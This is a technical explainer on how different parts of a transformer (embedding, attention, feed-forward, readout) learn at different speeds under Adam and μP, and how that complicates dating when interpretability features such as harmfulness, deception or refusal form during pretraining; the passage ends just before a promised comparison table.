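# Uneven learning speeds across the parts of a transformer, and when safety-relevant features form

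## The parts of a transformer, the training step and the features in question

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, over many thousands of steps to improve these predictions. Some weights turn tokens into vectors, others move information between tokens, and others turn the last vector into a prediction. They all start training on the same step and learn from the same text, but they learn at different speeds. This matters for working out when a model first represents harmful intent or picks up a habit of flattering its users, because the answer may depend on which parts of the network had matured when someone checked.

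*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained small models that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. Their final losses agreed within 0.06 nats, but checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the same early step behaved quite differently from run to run. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so 0.06 nats is a difference of about 6 percent in that probability. Dating a capability from early checkpoints would therefore give different dates for runs whose finished models look equivalent. How far differences in learning speed explain when safety-relevant features form is still mostly inferred, since few experiments measure learning speeds and date such features in the same run.

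### One token's path through the network

He and colleagues use the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" as one of their grammar items. The right continuation is "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural, although the nearest noun is singular. The model makes this prediction at the position of the last token, "cabinet".

The embedding is a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row holds n numbers, where n is the width of the model: 2,048 in Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights. Looking up "cabinet" yields a vector, and this vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, write one layer as two additions:

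$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

No layer overwrites the vector. A layer can only add to it, though what it adds may cancel something an earlier layer put there.

Only attention moves information between positions, and it uses two sets of weights. The query-key weights turn the vector at "cabinet" into a query and the vector at each position up to that point into a key. The dot product of query and key is a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. If "keys" scored 2, "the" scored 0 and there were no other tokens, the shares would be 0.88 and 0.12. The value-output weights turn each position's vector into some content, which is multiplied by that position's share, and the sum is written into the residual stream at "cabinet". So the query-key weights have to pick out "keys" and the value-output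 weights have to carry over the fact that it is plural, and neither set is useful without the other. The split goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which a course page by the Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, also credits with the idea of the residual stream. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel; Pythia-1B has eight per layer.

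The feed-forward block, or MLP, then transforms each position separately. It expands the vector (to four times the width in Pythia), applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. Pythia differs slightly from the two equations above because its attention and feed-forward blocks both take the same x as input, and the layer adds both outputs to x at once.

Normalization rescales a vector to a standard overall size, which keeps the numbers in range, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Models apply it at different points. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) contrasts Pythia, which normalizes the input to each block, with OLMo 2 and 3, which normalize the output. OLMo 2 and 3 also normalize the queries and keys so that attention scores cannot grow too large.

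The readout, also called the output matrix or unembedding, follows the last layer and a final normalization. It has one row per vocabulary token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the final hidden state. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model gets the grammar right if "are" scores higher than "is".

A parameter group is a set of weights with one role, and it can have its own learning rate. The groups differ a lot in size. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) gives the dimensions of Pythia-1B. The figures below follow from those dimensions and the model's vocabulary table of 50,304 rows.

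| Parameter group in Pythia-1B | Weights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 103 million | 10% |
| Query-key weights, all layers | 134 million | 13% |
| Value-output weights, all layers | 134 million | 13% |
| Feed-forward weights, all layers | 537 million | 53% |
| Normalization weights and all biases | 0.4 million | under 0.1% |
| Readout | 103 million | 10% |

These shares change with model size. In the 31-million-parameter models of He and colleagues, the readout holds about 42 percent of the weights, so an experiment on the readout involves nearly half the network. Some models have no separate readout. OLMo-1B, according to the settings in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), uses one shared matrix for embedding and readout, so the two can't have different learning rates. Biderman and colleagues kept them separate in Pythia because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability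 research easier.

### The training step

At each step the model predicts every next token in a batch of text, about two million tokens in Pythia's case. The training program then computes the gradient, which is a number for each weight: how much the loss would rise per unit of increase in that weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, moves each weight against its gradient g by an amount proportional to it:

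$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g$$

Here η is the learning rate. Language models almost always train with Adam instead, or with its variant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages per weight, m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient, and divides one by the square root of the other:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

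Suppose the learning rate is 0.001, and one weight has a gradient of 0.5 and another a gradient of 0.0005. SGD moves the first weight by 0.0005 and the second by 0.0000005, a thousand times less. On Adam's first step, the corrected averages are g and g². Adam divides the first by the square root of the second, which gives 1 or −1. Both weights therefore move by 0.001 despite their different gradients, and they continue to do so on each step as long as the gradients stay steady.

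The size of Adam's step still depends on how consistent the gradient is. Suppose the second weight's gradient flips sign at random from batch to batch. With the common setting that keeps 90 percent of the old average at each step, m stays near zero and the typical step shrinks to about a quarter of the learning rate, in no particular direction. After 100 steps, a weight with a steady gradient has moved by 100 times the learning rate, while the weight with the random gradient has typically moved by about 10 times the learning rate. Under Adam, then, a large gradient does not by itself make a layer learn fast. Differences in speed have to come from how steady the gradients are, or from how much the same step of 0.001 changes the network's output when applied to different groups of weights.

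The cancellation also depends on ε being small. Pythia uses 10⁻⁸, which is negligible. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* lists 10⁻⁵ for OLMo-1B, along with a cap of 1 on the overall length of the gradient. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over a billion weights is about 0.00003 per weight, so ε reduces each step by roughly a quarter. The reduction is larger for groups with smaller gradients, so gradient size still affects step size under these settings.

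Training begins with a warmup, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. One reason for this is that Adam's first step is already full-sized, as the arithmetic above shows, although it rests on a single batch. Pythia's warmup lasts 1,430 steps, which makes early step numbers misleading. At step 512 the rate is only 36 percent of its peak, and the first 512 steps add up to about 92 steps at the full rate. After warmup the rate declines slowly. For the 7-billion-parameter model in Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues' *Olmo 3* (2025), it falls from 0.0003 to a tenth of that.

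AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks each weight at every step by a small fraction, the learning rate times a decay constant, regardless of the gradient. With Pythia-1B's peak learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay constant of 0.1, a weight that received no gradient would fall to about 37 percent of its value in 33,000 steps. Many recipes deliberately treat parts of the network differently by exempting some parameter groups from decay. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches Between a Language Model* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-1B uses a constant of 0.1 everywhere except the embeddings. A later run in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) exempts the normalization weights and the readout as well as the embeddings.

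Papers disagree about the weight decay constant used to train Pythia. He and colleagues use 0.1 as part of Pythia's recipe, and *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) cites the Pythia paper for a setup with the same value, but *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reconstructs Pythia's training with 0.01. At 0.01, the same shrinkage would take 330,000 steps, longer than the whole run, so decay could hardly explain anything about Pythia's timing.

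### Features, and what it means for one to appear

In interpretability research, a feature is a direction in a model's activations or weights that represents something recognizable. In the cabinet example, hidden states after plural subjects may lie further along some direction than hidden states after singular ones. That direction would then be a feature for grammatical number, and a new hidden state's position along it would indicate whether the model has read a singular or plural subject.

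A feature is safety-relevant if it represents something that bears on whether the model harms or misleads people. The usual examples are harmfulness (the text or request concerns something dangerous), deception (a statement is false and meant to mislead), sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy) and refusal (the model is about to decline). One way to find these features is to use persona vectors, which are directions that separate text showing a trait from text showing its opposite. Harmfulness can describe what the model has read, whereas refusal describes what it is about to do. A harmfulness feature is not a bad sign in itself, because a model would struggle to refuse dangerous requests selectively without some way to recognize them.

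"The feature appeared at step 5,000" can mean three things.

Saying that a feature has formed may mean that it exists. The standard test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the information from hidden states. If the probe succeeds, He and colleagues call the information available. Even an untrained network passes along a good deal of information about its input, so careful researchers also run the probe at step 0 and count only what training has added.

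It may mean that the model uses the feature. A probe cannot establish this, because the later layers may not use the direction that the probe found. Testing it requires intervening on the hidden state, by erasing the direction or pushing the state along it, and checking whether the answer changes.

Or it may mean that the feature shows in the model's answers, which differ in the way we would expect from the feature. When the model's own readout gives the correct answer the higher score, He and colleagues call this native expression.

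Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, shows that a feature can be present in a model at the end of pretraining without reaching its answers. The study asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions (the same models after further training as assistants) whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes on the hidden states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts backwards. A bias toward answering "human" cannot explain the reversed rankings, because it would shift all the answers alike. Post-training made these answers somewhat less accurate on average, but it improved answers about whether negated statements were true. Probes read the truth of those statements almost perfectly in every model, while the answers of several base models did not reflect it until post-training. The study compared finished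 base models with their later stages, so it does not show when during pretraining the features formed.

A model that gives safe answers early in training may already contain a troubling feature, and a probe can find such a feature even if nothing depends on it. Uneven learning speeds could also shift one of the three dates without shifting the others. For instance, a readout that learns slowly could delay when a feature shows in the output without delaying when it forms in the hidden states.

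### Pythia and OLMo

To date anything, researchers need checkpoints from along the way, and most of the evidence comes from two families of models that publish them.

Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, has eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a version without near-duplicates. All models in a set saw the same data in the same order. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints: one at initialization, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. There is no checkpoint at the end of warmup, step 1,430, and the nearest are at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

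OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also releases the training data and code. OLMo's training runs are far longer. After pretraining, Olmo 3 7B trains on 100 billion tokens of selected material and another 50 billion of long documents. Ettinger and colleagues released all the intermediate checkpoints.

| | Tokens per step | Pretraining steps | Pretraining tokens | Warmup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
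| Pythia, all sizes | 2,097,152 | 143,000 | 300 billion | 1,430 steps (1%) |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2,097,152 | 1,907,359 | 4 trillion | about 4,000 steps (0.2%) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4,194,304 | about 1.41 million | 5.93 trillion | 2,000 steps (0.14%) |

Papers often give dates as a percentage of training, which the table shows can be misleading. For Pythia, one percent of the run is 3 billion tokens, which is when warmup ends. For Olmo 3 7B, it is 59 billion tokens, long after warmup.

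Pythia is also old. Ai2 points out in *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A model that weak may never form the more elaborate features that worry safety researchers. Ai2 released Olmicro on November 30, 2026, intended as a modern counterpart, with five sizes from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and 1,707 checkpoints. But 80 percent of Olmicro's layers are recurrent and have no ordinary attention, so findings about Pythia's query-key weights can carry over directly only to the remaining fifth.

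## How to tell when part of a network has settled

Published checkpoints let anyone compare a layer partway through training with the same layer at the end, but whether the layer seems settled can depend on what is compared. Suppose that between two checkpoints a feed-forward block starts to write its output along different directions in the residual stream, and the later layers change to read from the new directions. Many weights have moved, but the model's predictions are the same. Someone comparing the weights would conclude that the block was still learning, while someone comparing the predictions would conclude that it had finished. Published claims about which parts of a network settle first often disagree for this reason.

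"Convergence" can also mean that separate runs grow more alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared Pythia models that started from different random seeds. The models grew more alike between about step 16 and step 256, then less alike until about step 2,000, and then slowly more alike again. While they were growing less alike, they were all getting better at prediction, but in different ways. This comparison does not show when a given part of one run stopped changing.

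### Weights and their singular values

The strictest test compares a weight matrix with its final version. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats each matrix as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between that vector at a given step and at the end of training. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, whatever their lengths. Any difference in direction lowers the cosine, even one that other layers compensate for, as in the example above.

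A looser test uses the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

This splits the matrix into channels. Each channel takes the input's component along one direction (a column of V), multiplies it by a number called a singular value (an entry of Σ), and writes the result along one output direction (a column of U). The singular values form the spectrum. Zhang and colleagues divide them by their sum to keep only their relative strengths, so values of 3 and 1 become 0.75 and 0.25.

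In GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters and LLaMA models with 0.5 and 2 billion, the weight spectra came close to their final shape early in training, while the weights were still far from their final values. In the smallest model, the change in the spectrum's shape peaked at about 0.01 per step during the first 1,000 steps and then fell to about 0.0001. The loss dropped from about 10 to about 4 in those 1,000 steps and improved only slowly afterwards. The spectra of feed-forward weights changed less than those of attention weights throughout, but both became stable at about the same time.

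The proposed explanation is that weight matrices start small and grow, while the learning rate limits the size of each step. A step of length 0.1 changes a matrix with an overall length of 10 by 1 percent, but changes one with a length of 50 by only 0.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a one-layer transformer with a fixed readout and no weight decay, this growth eventually makes the change in the spectrum's shape fall below a bound proportional to the learning rate divided by the length of the matrix.

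Early settling dates based on spectra deserve some suspicion, because any two lists of positive numbers sorted from largest to smallest look fairly similar by cosine similarity. For example, the spectrum of a large random square matrix has a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with a flat spectrum. Measuring the spectrum's change per step avoids this problem, but the result depends on the learning rate. When Zhang and colleagues cut the rate tenfold partway through a GPT-2 run, the spectrum's movement dropped at once, yet the loss began to fall again. A LLaMA run with weight decay had more spectral movement and a lower final loss than a run without it. They conclude that spectral stability is a sign of slow progress and should not be used to measure performance.

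The larger limitation of a spectrum is that it contains no directions. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining OLMo 2 models on mathematics, code and other specialised text. The spectra barely changed, but the singular vectors (the columns of U and V) rotated. Putting the old singular values back into the newly trained model made no difference to its quality. So a model can learn a new domain while its spectra barely change, and someone who tracked only the spectra would have concluded that the weights had settled before the new training began.

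Borodin and colleagues also found late changes in the spectra of individual attention heads. They trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens. The heads' spectra had outliers and narrow peaks in the two models trained on more tokens but not in the 20-billion-token model, while the feed-forward spectra kept roughly the same simple shape in all three. These were separate runs, each with its own full learning-rate schedule, so differences between the finished models are only indirect evidence about the stages of a single run. The lengths of the weight matrices peaked at around 100 billion tokens, which conflicts with the assumption in Zhang and colleagues' proof that weights keep growing.

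Effective rank condenses a spectrum into one number, roughly the number of channels that a matrix really uses. With p₁, p₂ and so on standing for the singular values after division by their sum,

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

A matrix with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4. One with singular values of 3 and 1 has an effective rank of about 1.75, because the second channel is weaker than the first. Very different matrices can have the same effective rank, so a flat curve means only that the matrix keeps using about the same number of channels.

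### Similarity of activations

Another approach ignores the weights and looks at what a layer produces. Diehl Martinez and colleagues ran the same text through different checkpoints of Pythia and recorded what each attention and feed-forward block added to the residual stream. They compared each checkpoint with the last one by centered kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\text{CKA}(A_t, A_T) = \frac{\lVert A_t^\top A_T \rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_t^\top A_t \rVert_F \; \lVert A_T^\top A_T \rVert_F}$$

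A is the matrix of one block's activations, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, after each column's mean has been subtracted. The subscripts t and T refer to the current and final checkpoints, and the double bars with an F mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

An equivalent way to calculate CKA starts with a table for each checkpoint, containing the dot products between the activations of every pair of tokens. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It equals 1 if the tokens' activations keep the same arrangement, even if the whole arrangement has rotated or grown. The block in the opening example would therefore score 1 if its new directions were a rotation of the old ones. If the activations have only one coordinate, CKA is the squared correlation, so 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7.

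CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a block's output varies along one direction, and during training it gains a second, independent direction with a tenth of the variance. The CKA between the checkpoints before and after this change is 0.995. A feature for deception or harmful intent could also account for a small share of the variance, so it could form long after CKA had levelled off.

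A high similarity score also needs a baseline, because some similarity comes from the architecture alone. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used CKA to compare different models and found that randomly initialized models were more similar to each other than trained ones were. A comparison over training should therefore include the untrained network.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues studied five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on the deduplicated Pile. They measured activations on the last batch of training data at all the early checkpoints up to step 512, at steps 1,000 and 3,000, and then at every 10,000th step to the end. A fifth of the way through training, at around step 29,000, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's similarity to its final state, averaged over its layers, was about 0.8 for feed-forward activations and 0.7 for attention. The models with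 70 and 160 million parameters scored around 0.5. At every size, earlier layers approached their final state sooner than later ones. The larger models had higher averages because more of their later layers also settled early.

Diehl Martinez and colleagues also found that layers tended to settle earlier when their weights and gradients had a higher effective rank, meaning that they spread over more of the available dimensions. For attention weights, the correlation between early settling and high effective rank fell from 1.00 in the two smallest models to 0.73 in the largest. For feed-forward weights, it fell from 0.63 to 0.11, perhaps because nearly all feed-forward layers above the smallest model size had a high effective rank. The researchers describe the link as purely correlational, and they did not test whether raising a layer's rank made it settle faster.

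The study set a loose threshold for settling early, a CKA of at least 0.45 by 10 percent of training. The final checkpoint is an awkward standard for the small models because their performance tends to get worse late in pretraining. A small model that scores 0.5 at 20 percent may have been slow to learn, or its activations may have later drifted away from a state that worked better. The study dates from 2024 and covers only Pythia, a family of models from 2023, so its percentages are best taken as a record of how those models trained.

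### Change in the output per step

A measure of progress during a run cannot depend on the finished model. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison (2025), in *Function-Space Learning Rates*, instead estimate how much the model's output would change if only one weight matrix took its next step. For matrix number ℓ, the change in the output f is approximately

$$\Delta_\ell f \approx \sum_{ij} \Delta W^{\ell}_{ij} \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial W^{\ell}_{ij}}$$

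Multiplying each weight's step by an output score's sensitivity to that weight, then adding the products, gives an estimate of how much the score changes. The function-space learning rate is the typical size (root mean square) of this change over all tokens and output scores. Computing it exactly would take one backward pass for every score of every token. Milsom and colleagues avoid this by adding the scores together with random coefficients and computing the gradient of the sum. The variance of the change in this sum, over different random coefficients, equals the mean square they need. With some averaging, one extra backward pass every 100 training steps is enough.

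They applied this to a two-layer transformer of width 128, trained on Wikipedia text with Adam at a constant learning rate. The function-space rate fell steadily for every type of weight except the embedding, where it rose. They suggest this may be because the untrained layers above the embedding scramble its signal at first, so the embedding gains influence as those layers improve. The second matrix of each feed-forward block had about ten times as much effect per step as the readout, which surprised them because the readout produces the scores directly.

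By this measure, the embedding becomes less settled while the other groups become more settled. But the measure includes only the size of a change, so a matrix that jitters back and forth can score as high as one that makes steady progress.

*LCA*, by Lan, Liu and colleagues, takes into account the direction in which weights move. It divides the change in loss at each training step among the individual weights, crediting those whose movement lowered the loss and penalizing those whose movement raised it. In image classifiers, barely more than half of the weights helped on any given step, and some entire layers moved against the training gradient on average. Different layers learned in bursts that often peaked on the same step. This is evidence against layers taking turns, although layers that learn in the same bursts could still finish at different times.

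### Dictionaries shared across checkpoints

The measures so far give one number per layer or matrix. To follow an individual feature, researchers use learned dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something recognizable. Training a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint does not work well, because feature 500 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 500 in the next. He and colleagues point out that matching features afterwards is also error-prone, since dictionaries trained from different seeds learn partly different features.

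*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for several sources at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) applied it to pretraining checkpoints.

1. Run the same token, in the same context, through all three checkpoints and record the hidden state from the middle layer of each: x₁, x₂ and x₃.

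2. Combine them into one list f of feature activations. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\, x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

3. Reconstruct each hidden state from this shared list with a separate decoder matrix:

$$\hat{x}_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\, f + b^{c}_{\text{dec}}$$

4. Adjust all the matrices to reduce the reconstruction error plus a penalty:

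$$\sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c \rVert^2 + \sum_c \sum_i f_i \, \lVert W^{c}_{\text{dec},i} \rVert$$

The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its decoder direction at each checkpoint. This keeps most features at zero for any given token and shortens the direction at any checkpoint where the feature does little to improve the reconstruction. Feature 500 is the same entry at every checkpoint but has a separate direction at each, and the lengths of those directions show where it is present. If its length is 0.2 at an early checkpoint and 0.6 at a later one, the later checkpoint's share of the total is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. A share near 1 suggests a new feature, and a share near 0.5 suggests a stable one.

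To check whether the model uses a feature, Bayazit and colleagues also estimated how much the model's preference for the correct word over the wrong one would drop if the feature's activation were zero. They then compared this effect across checkpoints. They tested the method on grammatical agreement in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each, using dictionaries of 16,384 features. Replacing the real hidden states with the dictionaries' reconstructions mostly raised the loss by less than 0.2 nats, even at early checkpoints. This error is modest, but the dictionaries may still have missed some features.

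One study chose checkpoints by tracking both accuracy and the similarity of middle-layer activations. OLMo's accuracy on agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its middle-layer activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. Someone judging by accuracy alone would conclude that the middle layers had settled after about 1 percent of the run.

A crosscoder can date a feature only to an interval between the checkpoints it was given. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active on many unrelated inputs, which makes them hard to interpret. If the same is true of checkpoints, newly formed features, which matter most for dating, would be harder to recognize than those present all along. For readout weights, He and colleagues use a related dictionary with one direction per feature at each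 checkpoint.

### Do networks settle from the bottom up?

An older view was that the bottom layers of a network, those nearest the input, would learn slowly. In *Layer-Specific Adaptive Learning Rates for Deep Networks*, Singh, De and colleagues (2015) attributed this to vanishing gradients. The gradient passes backwards from the output through every layer, and it can be extremely small by the time it reaches the bottom. They proposed giving each layer its own learning rate.

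Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, reported the opposite order. Their method keeps the directions that explain 99 percent of the variance in each of two sets of activations, finds the pairs of directions that correlate best, and averages the correlations. Unlike CKA, it counts weak and strong directions equally once they pass the 99 percent cut. They trained a convolutional and a residual network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and compared every layer during training with every layer of the finished network. Except for the very top layers, the layers near the input reached their final representations first. Raghu and colleagues then froze layers one after another from the bottom during training, which saved computation and improved accuracy on new images.

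Later studies found the same order elsewhere. *AutoFreeze* (2021) used the same similarity score while fine-tuning a language model on film reviews, and the first five layers came close to their final state within one pass through the data. The paper aimed to freeze layers as they settled, but it could not use the score to decide when to freeze them, because the score requires the final weights. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* also found that shallow layers tend to converge faster, and attributed this to a smoother loss. When the loss curves gently with respect to a layer's weights, the gradient changes little from one step to the next, so the layer can make steady progress.

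Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, note that explanations for bottom-up convergence conflict. Shallow layers may stop changing early because a smooth loss led them quickly to a good state, or because their gradients vanish as the loss falls, whether or not they have reached a good state. Comparing a layer with its final state cannot distinguish these cases, because a stuck layer matches its final state as closely as a finished one does. The freezing experiment cannot distinguish them either, because freezing a stuck layer does not hurt performance. A better test would be to raise the learning rate of the shallow layers late in training. If the loss then fell further than it did under the same increase in other layers, the shallow layers had probably been stuck.

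For transformers, the vanishing-gradient explanation looks weaker. Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size, as long as ε is negligible. Normalization also helps. In *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks*, Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2024) modelled networks with normalization layers and proved that, at a constant learning rate, the layers' effective learning rates even out over time. Above a critical learning rate, the differences first widen. Neither argument shows that a smoother loss is the cause in transformers. Diehl Martinez and colleagues observed the bottom-up order in Pythia but tested neither explanation.

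*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) presents evidence for the reverse order. Billa trained six small transformers on eight tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and computed the effective rank of the hidden states at each layer. The rank dropped sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps and later recovered. In all 32 combinations of task and model tested by layer, the drop was largest near the output and smallest near the input. Billa takes this as evidence against the idea that features build up from the bottom. It does count against the idea that the top layers reorganize only after the bottom ones, but it does not contradict the CKA results, because a layer that changes early can still be the last to settle.

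*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tracks how much information each layer keeps about the input and the correct answer. It reports that the lower layers change first early in training, and that later in the same run the top layers are the first to discard information about the input.

The bottom-up claim is reasonably accurate about when activations come to resemble their final state, but it is a poor guide to when particular features gain influence. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) measured how concepts in the hidden states affected model output at six layers and eight points in training. In the Pythia models, the effects changed over training at every layer sampled, including the early ones. Between the first and last checkpoints, the centre of the effect on the output distribution moved to later layers in six of the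 seven models under one of the study's objectives, and in all seven under another. The study's other results on location varied from model to model. Even if Pythia's early layers settle first, the place where a concept has most influence can still move afterwards.

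## How width sets the learning rate each layer needs

Width is one reason the parts of a transformer learn at different speeds. Adam moves every weight by about the same amount per step. In most layers, each output is a sum over n inputs, where n is the model's width, so a step of a given size changes the output more in a wider model. The embedding and the normalization gains involve no such sum, so width doesn't change how much a step affects their outputs. A learning rate that suits every parameter group in a narrow model therefore can't suit all of them in a wide one.

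### The effect of one Adam step

The hidden weights are all the matrices between the embedding and the readout: query-key, value-output and feed-forward. One coordinate of such a matrix's output is

$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\, x_j$$

where the x's are the coordinates of the incoming vector. Normalization keeps their typical size at about 1. Suppose the batch contains a single token. The gradient for the weight W_ij is then g_i x_j, where g_i is the rate at which the loss rises with h_i. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each gradient, so it changes W_ij by −η sign(g_i) sign(x_j). The output changes by

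$$\Delta h_i = -\eta\, \text{sign}(g_i) \sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_j| \approx -\eta\, n\, \text{sign}(g_i)$$

Each weight moves in a direction that depends on the sign of its input, so all n terms in this sum push h_i in the same direction. With a learning rate of 0.001, h_i moves by about 0.26 at width 256 and by about 4.1, four times its usual size, at width 4096. To keep this movement the same at every width, the learning rate of hidden weights has to fall as 1/n.

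The random weights at the start of training behave differently. Their signs are unrelated to the input, so most of the n contributions cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Starting weights of size 1/√n (a variance of 1/n) therefore give outputs of about 1, while changes to those weights must be as small as 1/n. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which worked out these rules for Adam, explains the two cases using the central limit theorem for sums of unrelated terms and the law of large numbers for sums of related ones. Researchers call weights and inputs aligned when their products add up as related terms do.

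In the embedding, each coordinate of the vector for "cabinet" is a single weight. A step of η moves it by η regardless of width, so the learning rate can stay the same as the model gets wider. The same is true of the gains in a normalization layer, each of which multiplies one coordinate.

The readout sums over n coordinates to produce a token's score, so its learning rate has to fall as 1/n, like that of the hidden weights. Its starting weights should also shrink as 1/n. During training, the gradient reaches the last hidden state through the readout, so the hidden state tends to move along the readout's row for the correct token. When the n coordinates of that movement are multiplied by the row's weights, the products tend to add up instead of cancelling. If each coordinate moves by about 1, starting weights of size 1/√n would shift the score by about √n, while weights of size 1/n keep the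 shift at about 1.

The same issue arises on a smaller scale in attention scores. A standard transformer divides the dot product of query and key by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in one head's query, before applying softmax. This is right for unrelated vectors. But queries and keys both come from the residual stream, and training makes them correlated, so their dot product grows in proportion to d. *Tensor Programs V* therefore divides by d. If d grew from 64 to 256 and the vectors stayed perfectly correlated, scores divided by √d would double from 8 to 16, and softmax would give nearly all the weight to a single token. The choice matters less when designers widen a model by adding heads and keep d fixed, because d and √d then differ only by a constant factor.

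*Tensor Programs V* checked these predictions by training transformers of different widths for four Adam steps with a single learning rate. Attention scores and token scores changed more in wider models, while the embeddings changed by the same amount at every width. With the corrected rules, width had little effect on any of the three.

### Two parameterizations

Standard parameterization (SP) requires only that activations neither grow nor shrink with width at the start of training. Maximal update parameterization (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021 for networks trained with SGD, requires the same of the changes that training makes. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, set out the two schemes for AdamW in a common form:

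| Parameter group | Multiplier, both | Initial variance, SP | Initial variance, μP | Learning rate, SP | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/n | 1 |
| Normalization gains | none | none | none | 1/n | 1 |
| Hidden weights | 1 | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
| Readout | 1 | 1/n | 1/n² | 1/n | 1/n |

Each entry shows how a quantity changes with width, so 1 means it stays the same. The multiplier is a fixed number that scales a layer's output. The remaining difference is that attention scores are divided by √d in SP and by d in μP.

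Authors disagree about which learning rates to list for SP. Kalra and Barkeshli use 1/n for every group because hidden layers need it. *Tensor Programs V* uses a constant because the default in common software doesn't adjust for width. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, allow any power of n because in practice people retune the rate at each model size. All three versions give every group the same rate, which makes the groups' learning speeds diverge as models widen.

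μP tables also look different from one paper to the next, often without any real difference. With Adam, multiplying a layer's output by a constant and dividing both its starting weights and its learning rate by that constant leaves training unchanged, provided ε is negligible. A readout with a learning rate of 1/n and no multiplier therefore trains exactly like one with a constant rate and a multiplier of 1/n, if the starting weights are adjusted to match. The second form is useful for models that share one matrix between embedding and readout, because the multiplier reduces the effect of each step only where the matrix acts as a readout. (One passage in the appendix of *Tensor Programs V* gives embeddings an Adam rate that grows with n, but the paper's tables and its worked transformer keep it constant, as the lookup argument requires.)

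### From width 256 to width 4096

*Tensor Programs V* used μP to transfer settings from a small model to a large one. It searched for good settings on a model of width 256 with about 40 million weights, then used them to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with width 4096. The search took 7 percent as much compute as the pretraining. μP is useful in practice because the best learning rate for a small model stays close to the best for a large one, a property known as learning rate transfer.

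In this example, the width grows sixteenfold, and all groups train with a learning rate of 0.001 in the small model. The table below compares μP with SP under three choices of SP's single learning rate, assuming full alignment.

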